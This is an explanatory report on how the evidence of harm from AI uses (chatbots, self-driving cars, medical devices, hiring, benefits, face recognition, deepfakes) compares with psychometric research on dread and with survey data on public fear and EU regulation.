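In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a controlled trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

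Other experiments found benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that a short session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a trial of 210 adults, Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians designed and supervised, reduced symptoms of depression by about half, well beyond the improvement in a waiting-list group. Neither result shows that a commercial companion helps over the long term. In trials with more than 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues found that a month of daily emotional conversations brought no discernible lasting benefit to psychological or social health.

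All the participants in these trials were adults. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. With so many users, even a small average effect would add up to a great deal of harm or benefit, but no controlled study of comparable length shows whether AI companions harm or help teenagers.

### Self-driving cars

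Self-driving cars have the best data because companies record both crashes and miles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, reported on its first 127 million miles without a driver, up to September 2025. It had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo's researchers made the comparison, but they used crash reports that the company must file by law. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar reduction in injury claims.

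Deaths are too rare for such a firm conclusion. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would produce one or two. Statisticians' rule of thumb is that an event that has not happened in *n* trials very probably has a true rate below 3/*n*. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers on this measure.

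Crash rates also leave out other problems. The incidents Atherton lists include a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another that drove into floodwater. If robotaxis often delayed ambulances, people could die as a result, and crash rates would not include those deaths.

The evidence on driver assistance is less favourable. In 2024 the US road safety agency linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla publishes miles driven per crash, but Autopilot is used disproportionately on motorways, where all cars crash less often. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the age of the car and the driver, but Tesla has not released enough data for outsiders to do that.

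### Medicine

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common reason, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall shows that a product had a fault, but it doesn't show that anyone was hurt, and it may mean only a software update.

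Adverse event reports are more direct evidence of injury but are harder to interpret. TruDi is a system that guides surgeons' instruments inside the sinuses. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury involving TruDi before the manufacturer added AI to the system in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. One patient alleges that the system contributed to a stroke during an operation in 2023. The FDA does not verify that the device caused the reported events. The public record also does not show how many operations surgeons performed with each version, so the increase in reports may reflect greater use rather than a higher rate of problems.

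One of the clearest harms came from software that worked as intended. American hospitals selected patients for extra care using a program that ranked them by predicted medical costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 18% to 47%. The researchers had the program's scores and the patients' records, so the evidence of unfair treatment is strong, but they did not measure how many patients became sicker as a result.

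Medical AI also has strong evidence of benefit. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% less reading. Women in the AI group also had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. A hospital that avoids AI for this use may well be choosing the more harmful option.

### Decisions about jobs, loans, benefits and arrests

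Hiring software processes applications from an enormous but unknown number of people. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track applicants. In a discrimination lawsuit, the software company Workday disclosed that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools over a few years. Neither figure shows how many rejections depended on an AI's ranking.

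Researchers can test hiring software for bias directly. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) gave three language models more than 500 real CVs with the names changed. The models favored CVs with names common among white people in 85% of comparisons by race. This shows that the models were biased under those conditions, but anyone can download these models, while employers buy products with further filters and settings.

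Human recruiters also discriminate. In a field experiment, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. Some of the companies presumably used screening software, so the result is an imperfect human baseline.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers in the US paid over $450 million a year more for mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent risk. Lenders that relied on algorithms had similar gaps for some loans and smaller gaps for others, so there is little sign that the algorithms made the unfair pricing worse.

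The largest known scandals have been in public benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Unusually, the number of errors, the number of decisions and the cause are all known. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Officials chose whom to check partly by using a risk model that included nationality, but they did most of the damage by demanding full repayment for small mistakes.

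Michigan's system was simple. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from incident reports that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Counts of AI harm can therefore vary greatly depending on whether researchers include simple automated rules.

Police face recognition has led to more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the US, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. The evidence of causation is fairly good, because police files show that a false match started the investigation, though in several cases officers also skipped basic checks. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants often don't learn that a search took place. The rate per search could still be low, but American police do not publish a national count of searches.

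### Deepfakes

There is little doubt that AI causes the harm in sexual deepfakes, because the image it produces is itself the injury, but the victims are hard to count. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down twelve websites that carried fake pornography of about 1,200 people, and the OECD monitor has a single entry for all twelve sites. The AI Incident Database added only twelve incidents in this category between May and July. UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that someone had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys over incident reports for any harm this common. Surveys also miss some victims, since some never learn that an image exists and others may not want to tell an interviewer.

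Fraud figures are less reliable. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $890 million, roughly 4% of all losses reported to it. The number could be far too low, because victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic and many never complain. But some of those criminals would have stolen the money without AI. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one romance scam used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. Romance scams are much older than this software, and the indictment doesn't establish how many victims would have recognised an unaltered voice as a fraud.

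Researchers have struggled to find any denominator for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which they accept measures the tools' availability rather than people's exposure. They also describe how easily a weak number can come to be treated as firm evidence. Atherton (2026) wrote in a February blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

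### The evidence for each use

In the table, causal evidence is strong if researchers have compared similar cases with and without the AI, or if the AI's output is itself the harm. It is weak if the evidence is mainly that AI was present when the harm occurred. The last column shows whether the second column is more likely to overstate or understate the harm if read as the total that AI has caused.

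| Use | Harm measured | Exposure | Causal evidence | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting decision support | At least 1,443 civilian deaths in the first weeks of the Iran campaign; 157 at Minab | Some totals of targets hit; AI's share unknown | Weak overall; moderate for Minab | Far too high if all the deaths count as AI's; unrecorded deaths pull the other way |
| Autonomous weapons | No separate casualty count | Unknown | Weak | Too low |
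| AI companions and chatbots | Deaths alleged in lawsuits; estimated 4 million bad replies about self-harm in the US in 2025 | About 12 million such US conversations in 2025 | Weak for deaths; mixed trials for loneliness, none of them on minors | Unclear for deaths; too low for slow harms |
| Driverless cars | About 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 127 million miles to September 2025 | Strong for injuries, weak for deaths | Slightly too favourable, since the company chose the comparison |
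| Driver assistance | At least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes involving misuse | Miles known to makers, not comparable | Moderate | Unclear |
| Medical AI | 182 recalls of 60 devices; unverified injury reports | Devices known, uses unknown | Strong for some benefits and biases; weak for most injuries | Too low for missed injuries |
| Hiring | Bias in laboratory tests | At least hundreds of millions of applications; AI's share unknown | Strong in tests, weak in real use | Too low |
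| Credit | Over $450 million a year in unequal US mortgage costs, across all lenders | Mortgage records | Strong for the gap, weak for AI's part in it | Too high, since human lenders caused much of it |
| Public benefits | About 20,000 false fraud findings in Michigan's review | About 22,000 automated decisions reviewed | Strong | Too low, since few governments publish such reviews |
| Police face recognition | More than a dozen wrongful US arrests | Unknown | Moderate to strong | Too low |
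| Sexual deepfakes | At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a year | Unknown | Strong | Too low |
| Fraudulent deepfakes | About $890 million in US losses reported in 2025 | Unknown | Weak to moderate | Too low for unreported fraud; too high where AI made no difference |

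## What makes people fear a hazard and want it regulated?

Nobody can reliably estimate the rate of harm from most uses of AI, so voters and legislators have to judge the danger in some other way. People were in much the same position with nuclear power and food additives in the 1970s, when psychologists began to study how people make such judgements. The psychologists found that people do consider deaths, but that how frightening a hazard feels often better predicts whether they want it restricted.

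### Starr's accident statistics

The research grew out of doubts about a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who tried to estimate from accident records how safe a technology needs to be. Starr assumed that society had already reached a roughly ideal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer from existing death rates how much risk people accept. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

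Starr's famous ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks rests on little evidence. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, without estimating its benefit. His results also depended heavily on his assumptions. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives $100.

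Better accident records would still have shown only how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be. Someone who accepts a risk out of ignorance hasn't revealed a preference for it.

### How the psychometric method works

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues directly asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They recruited the participants through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. This approach became known as the psychometric method. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans and almost the same wording. The method has five steps.

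1. Each person judges the 30 items for either their risk of death or their benefit to society. The lowest item gets a 10, and one that seems twice as risky or beneficial gets a 20.
2. Each person says whether the present risk of each item is acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. The instructions explain that an unacceptable risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation".
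3. Each person rates every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits, such as how new the risk is and whether people take it voluntarily.
4. The researchers average the ratings, which gives each item one score per trait.
5. They calculate which traits rise and fall together across the 30 items. A statistical technique called factor analysis then replaces each group of related traits with a single combined score, or factor.

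The averages for four of the items in the repeat study show what factor analysis picks up.

| Trait (7 = most) | Nuclear power | Handguns | Vaccinations | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Harm is delayed | 4.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

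Nuclear power and handguns score higher than vaccinations and bicycles on all of the first three traits. The last two traits also rise and fall together, but they rank the items differently, with vaccinations highest and handguns lowest. Similar patterns hold across all 30 items, where the correlation is 0.75 between dread and fatality and 0.77 between delay and being unknown to those exposed. Because the traits overlap in this way, two factors account for 84% of the variation in the average scores on all nine.

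A larger study, of 90 hazards and 18 traits, produced the factors as researchers usually describe them. The dread factor covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair in who bears the risk, and threatening to future generations. The unknown factor covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. Researchers plot each hazard on a map with these factors as its axes. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) places the following hazards, among others, in the corners of the map.

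| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| **More unknown** | Microwave ovens, water chlorination, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology |
| **Better known** | Bicycles, cars, power mowers | Nerve gas, large dams, commercial aviation |

*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Only this factor corresponds directly to a term in the formula for expected harm. Researchers have since applied the nine traits to far more hazards. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* describes ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence.

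### Dread and the demand for strict rules

Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the riskier people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the more they want strict regulation to reduce it. The unknown factor matters less for these judgements.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, found that risk-assessment experts, by contrast, gave ratings that followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to treat risk and deaths as the same thing. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 20th and 7th. The researchers presumed that experts would also want regulation to follow expected deaths, but the risk ratings alone don't establish that.

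Much of the disagreement between experts and the public was about what "risk" should mean, rather than about the facts. Lay people's estimates of annual deaths were broadly similar to the official figures. Experts also gave nuclear power much the same trait ratings as everyone else. They agreed that it was involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded, but did not count any of this as risk.

Lay respondents also disagreed with official estimates about how many people a nuclear disaster could kill. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The figures are not quite comparable, because the official one leaves out later deaths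 from cancer, but this omission is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Lay people also consider deaths when they judge risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed average ratings of 84 hazards from the larger study, using regression to separate the effect of each trait from the others. People's own estimates of annual deaths were the second-best predictor of how risky a hazard seemed, after its effects on future generations, but they did not predict how much people dreaded it. If that is right, a company that halves the deaths from its product could make it seem less risky without making people dread it less.

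### When a small accident warns of a larger one

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and scientists expected few if any later cancers. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors worldwide, which together cost far more than the direct damage. The accident wasn't the only cause of the industry's decline, because American utilities had already been cancelling reactor orders for several years.

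Slovic and colleagues attribute the reaction to the accident's "signal value", meaning how much people think they can learn from it about future danger. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died. In another, the steering failed on a new model of car and three people died. People can learn little about buses in general from the bus crash, but the steering failure suggests that every car of that model may be dangerous.

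The more informative an accident was, the more worried the women said they would be and the more effort they thought society should put into preventing a repeat. The number of deaths determined how much suffering they thought the accident would cause, but had no relation to either of those answers.

A second study asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with a combination of the two. So the unknown factor may explain a lot about which accidents cause alarm, even though it does little to explain everyday fear. Both samples were small and the accidents were imaginary, but the second study's result is probably too strong to be a fluke.

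Reacting to a signal can be perfectly rational. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a new type of reactor has one serious accident in every 10,000 years of operation, but allows a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 500. These figures are invented. If the reactors then have an accident within their first 500 years of combined operation, the regulator has to ask how likely that was on each view. The chance was about 5% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher rate is correct is now:

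(0.10 × 0.63) ÷ (0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.58

The accident has roughly quadrupled the regulator's best estimate of the accident rate, even if nobody was hurt, and so has raised the estimated probability of harm per exposure. One more bus crash would barely change the estimate for buses, because the regulator has records of thousands of crashes.

The calculation justifies concern only when an accident is informative. An incident that looks like a warning can turn out to have an ordinary cause, and heavy news coverage can make an incident feel like stronger evidence than it is.

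### Useful hazards seem safer

People tend to think that something they value is less dangerous. Neither the 1978 study nor its repeat found an overall relationship between items' average risk and benefit ratings, but Gregory and Mendelsohn found one only after controlling for the other traits. When two hazards were otherwise similar, people rated the more enjoyable or economically useful one lower on both risk and dread. Enjoyment had the larger effect.

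The simple comparison may hide a link between perceived risk and benefit because people relate the two differently. Slovic and colleagues describe work by other researchers who sorted respondents by how they combined risk and benefit. Some respondents thought the riskiest activities were often the most beneficial, while others thought beneficial activities were safe and useless ones dangerous. Averaging the two groups would tend to cancel out both patterns.

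People tend to think a technology is less risky when they think it is more beneficial, and experiments suggest that this link is partly emotional. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported in 2000 that the link grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. Telling people that a technology had large benefits also often made them think it was less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its dangers.

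If people already lower their risk ratings of a hazard because of its benefits, a policymaker who uses those ratings and then subtracts the benefits will count them twice.

The reanalysis also weakens Starr's explanation. Once Gregory and Mendelsohn controlled for the other traits, whether people chose a risk made almost no difference to how risky or dreadful it seemed. They suggest that choice may be a proxy for other things, such as personal benefit. People choose to ski because they enjoy it, and that enjoyment, rather than the choice, may make the risk tolerable.

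### Does averaging exaggerate the pattern?

Most of the strong correlations come from averages, which hide disagreements between people. Slovic and colleagues checked this by going back to the answers of 95 lay people. They first compared average ratings across hazards. Then, for each hazard, they tested whether the people who scored it high on a trait also thought it risky.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Between hazards | Between people, for the same hazard |
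|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood that an accident is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards (a correlation of 0.68), but less than 4% of the variation between people (a correlation of 0.19).

Researchers who defend averaging reply that careless answers and different ways of using a seven-point scale add noise to individual ratings, which averaging removes. The participants may also have been too alike. If everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people rate it riskier than others do. A separate study of 367 people deliberately included both environmentalists and nuclear engineers, and found many of the same relationships when it compared individuals.

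The reply is reasonable but limited. The averages are good evidence on why the public fears nuclear power more than bicycles, but poor evidence on why one voter fears nuclear power more than another does. The comparison between hazards is the relevant one for explaining why laws treat some technologies more strictly than others. However, a few angry constituents who contact a legislator don't represent the average.

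### Who chooses the traits?

Participants can rate only the traits that researchers list. When another team asked open questions about industrial sites, nobody spontaneously mentioned effects on future generations, although that trait had looked important in the questionnaires.

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, without using the list of traits. Their participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though its trait ratings were quite different from theirs. This kind of similarity may explain some reactions better than the map does. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, people became nervous about other over-the-counter medicines but not about food, which would have been just as easy to poison.

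Similarity judgements can mislead because people may compare hazards on grounds unrelated to danger. In one study, participants judged nuclear power to be much like other ways of generating electricity, presumably because they all produce electricity. Slovic and colleagues accept that there is no single correct map of hazards and recommend using several methods together.

### Do the findings last?

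The two factors have replicated fairly well, but some traits have shifted between them. In the 1978 data, involuntary exposure and lack of control were associated mainly with the unknown factor. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, lack of control was associated with the dread factor instead, and involuntary exposure was split between the two.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed American attitudes to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, fatality and gut-level dread grouped together, as did being unknown to scientists and being unknown to the public. Control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor in two of the four. The first two groupings are probably reliable, but there is weaker support for claims that people fear a hazard because they cannot control it or did not choose it.

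Ratings of a hazard can also change over time. By 2013 nuclear power had fallen from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 items, though it was still the most dreaded. Vaccinations had risen on both the dread and unknown factors since 1978, even though they had become safer.

People do not always want the strictest regulation for the hazards they consider most dangerous. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greatest, but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between perceived risk and desired reduction. Their participants rated handguns as the most dangerous item, yet on average wanted almost no change in the risk from handguns. They wanted skiing to be between seven and twelve times safer.

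The sample was small, and it is hard to believe that Americans would rather restrict skiing than handguns. A few extreme answers may have distorted the averages, or the question may have confused people. The result could also mean that fear no longer leads people to demand action. Either way, it shows that thinking something is dangerous and wanting the government to act are separate opinions. Someone can fear guns and still oppose gun control for reasons that no combination of the nine traits can explain.

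### Fear and social groups

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychometric studies miss the social processes that determine which dangers a society worries about. In their view, known as cultural theory, beliefs about risk reflect a group's values and interests. People who distrust big business may find industrial hazards especially frightening because the danger confirms what they already think of the companies responsible.

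Some of the psychologists' own data support this. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked nuclear power eighth, while students and the League of Women Voters both ranked it first. The club members ranked pesticides 15th, while the students ranked them fourth. All three groups rated the hazards' traits similarly, so they seem to have agreed on what the technologies were like but disagreed about how much those traits mattered.

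Slovic and colleagues replied that understanding how people think about risk can inform policy even if it doesn't settle every question, and accepted that political and social forces also shape the response to hazards. Cultural theory has had trouble producing better predictions. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist who has criticised both approaches, found that people's cultural outlook, as measured by questionnaires, typically explained only 5 to 10% of the variation in their risk ratings.

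## Do the rules follow public fear of particular AI uses?

If dread drives regulation, the uses of AI that frighten people most should face the strictest rules. The best test would compare the law with people's ratings of each use on the dread and unknown factors. Pollsters have mostly asked how risky, useful or acceptable a use seems, so their results test the explanation only indirectly.

### Eight uses in a German survey

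Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them for personal risk and usefulness, among other things. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. Eight of the 71 roughly match uses that have a stringency score in the EU.

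| Within ten years, AI... | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | EU stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | 0 |
| administers justice | 64.6 | −26.0 | 3 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 58.0 | −29.7 | 3 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | 3 |
| supervises behaviour in public | 45.8 | 4.1 | 4 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 42.1 | −13.4 | 3 |
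| drives cars independently | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3 |
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | −5.9 | 25.9 | 1 |

Warfare had the third-highest risk rating of all 71 statements, behind misuse by criminals and supervision of people's private lives.

The stringency scores combine the AI Act with product law and assume that the EU's postponed duties will take effect. Courts score 3 because the Act lists software that helps judges as high-risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the legislature and the Commission set the Act's risk classes through an abstract assessment. Nobody derived the classes from surveys, so if they match public fear, the reason is probably political pressure or shared instincts.

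The German survey is a limited test of the dread explanation. A single rating of risk cannot separate dread from unfamiliarity. None of the statements concerned AI companions for children, and the statement "Determines warfare" is much vaguer than choosing targets. Only about 230 people rated each statement, which gives each average a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the order of uses with similar ratings means little. The results came out after the EU had adopted the AI Act, so they can't show that the fears came before the law, though Germans may well have had the same fears earlier.

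### How one exemption changes the result

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Without warfare, the other seven uses have fear ranks from 1 to 7, with an average of 4. The five uses that score 3 share the middle stringency rank, which is also 4, so they add nothing to the correlation. Public surveillance has the highest stringency rank but is exactly in the middle for fear, so it adds nothing either. Only the chatbot for elderly people is left. It ranks lowest on both lists, three places below the average:

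rank correlation = (−3 × −3) ÷ √(28 × 18) ≈ 0.40

The numbers under the square root are the sums of squared distances from the average rank, 28 for fear and 18 for stringency. The entire positive correlation therefore comes from one harmless-sounding chatbot.

Warfare is the most feared of the eight uses and the only one with a score of 0. Adding it lowers the correlation to −0.14.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for hiring, lending and court software. Makers of such software don't have to meet these duties yet, but the duties will still apply, so the final scores stay the same. The table shows how the correlation changes if those three uses score 0 until the duties start, and if a different statement represents chatbots.

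| Version | Without warfare | With warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores, as above | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Elderly-care chatbot left out | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Elderly-care chatbot replaced by "reduces our need for interpersonal relationships" (risk 44.5) | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Only duties in force in December 2026 | −0.36 | −0.50 |

With so few uses, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.7 before chance became unlikely to explain it. None of these figures shows that European law follows public fear or runs against it. They mainly show how much the exemption for warfare matters, since including warfare lowers the correlation in every version.

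The third version also shows how much wording affects the way people rate AI companions. Germans saw little risk in a chatbot that talks to elderly people, but they rated AI causing loneliness at 39.8 and AI as a family member at 28.7, even though one product could fit all three descriptions.

### Do other surveys find the same order?

Researchers who asked different questions have ranked the uses differently. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 10,000 people about AI taking over the work of doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. According to heise online's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions*, people in almost every country feared AI judges most, and they feared AI journalists least. The result for judges agrees with the German survey,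 but the one for journalists fits less well, because Germans rated AI that writes news on its own at 50.3, above AI that decides on medical treatments.

Survey results on medical AI are even less consistent. People surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) rated medical uses such as assisted surgery the riskiest of the already familiar AI applications they were shown. But the 891 Germans surveyed for *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) found medical AI less threatening than software that screens applicants for jobs or loans. A correlation between fear and law could therefore change with the choice of survey.

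Dong and colleagues also offer a rival to the dread explanation. They argue that people fear AI in a job when the qualities they think it has don't match those they think the job needs. A judge needs fairness and moral judgement, which many people doubt a machine can have. This may explain why people fear AI judges more than AI doctors, even though a medical mistake is more likely to kill someone. But the two explanations overlap, because unfairness and lack of control are also part of the dread factor.

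In several surveys, people were more uneasy about AI that acts without a person. Kieslich and colleagues' respondents saw little threat in software that recognises a disease, predicts its course or recommends a therapy, but more in software that chooses the treatment alone. When Brauner and colleagues asked the 1,100 Germans what AI governance should focus on, 45% chose human control and supervision, and 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer. On this point the law does resemble public opinion, since many American rules are less strict when a person stays formally in charge.

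In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, who generally saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. The two groups held similar views of AI that diagnoses disease but differed over AI that decides legal cases, where the AI Act's caution is closer to the public's view.

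Findings about Germans also can't be generalized to everyone. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found German participants more cautious about AI than Chinese participants, though the two groups had only 52 and 60 people.

### Which military uses do people accept?

The German statement about warfare covers all military uses of AI together. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that separated six military uses. The 9,000 respondents, from the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Germany and the UK, rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7.

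| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Proposes actions during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using live data |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

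In all nine countries, people on average found the three non-lethal uses more appropriate than the three lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, identifying targets had the most support. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular of all six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK, where it was 3.89.

So most of these publics lean slightly towards accepting even the use they like least. The question may have made that use sound milder than usual, because it described a defensive battlefield system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled objections. They also ran the survey in January 2026, before the bombing of Iran and the strike on the Minab school. Those events may have changed opinions about targeting software in particular.

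The researchers then estimated which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses as a whole. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher were 0.45 points more supportive of military AI. People who scored one point higher on hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, were 0.17 points more supportive.

Surprisingly, people who thought AI more dangerous to society were *more* supportive of its military use. Among people whose other views were the same, each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own army to have AI because they think it is powerful and expect rival armies to use it. Or people who rate the risks highly may just think that AI is important. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

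Principled opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined. People who held this view were more likely to oppose fully autonomous killing, but those who saw more risk in AI in general were more supportive even of that.

These findings are compatible because the low rating for autonomous killing comes from comparing uses, while the coefficient for risk comes from comparing people. With older hazards, too, dread explained differences between hazards far better than differences between people. For AI, a country's most anxious citizens may likewise not be the ones who campaign for limits on weapons.

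### Do people want the army left out?

People can think an army may use AI and still want rules for how it does so. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

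People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and the gap was about the same for policing, warfare and the workplace. They preferred governments to firms as rule-makers for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

These answers don't show whether people want stricter rules for armies than for employers, because each choice was between two proposals for the same area. But they don't suggest that the public wants military AI exempt. The European exemption and the stalled talks in Geneva therefore seem to match public opinion poorly, even if most people accept many military uses.

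Public opinion in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, puts less pressure on governments to agree a treaty. Across all three areas, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that highly educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators mostly come from this group, so they may underestimate how much voters want safety rules.

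The study gives the dread explanation some support at the individual level, because people who thought AI was riskier or less predictable favoured safety more strongly.

### Police face recognition

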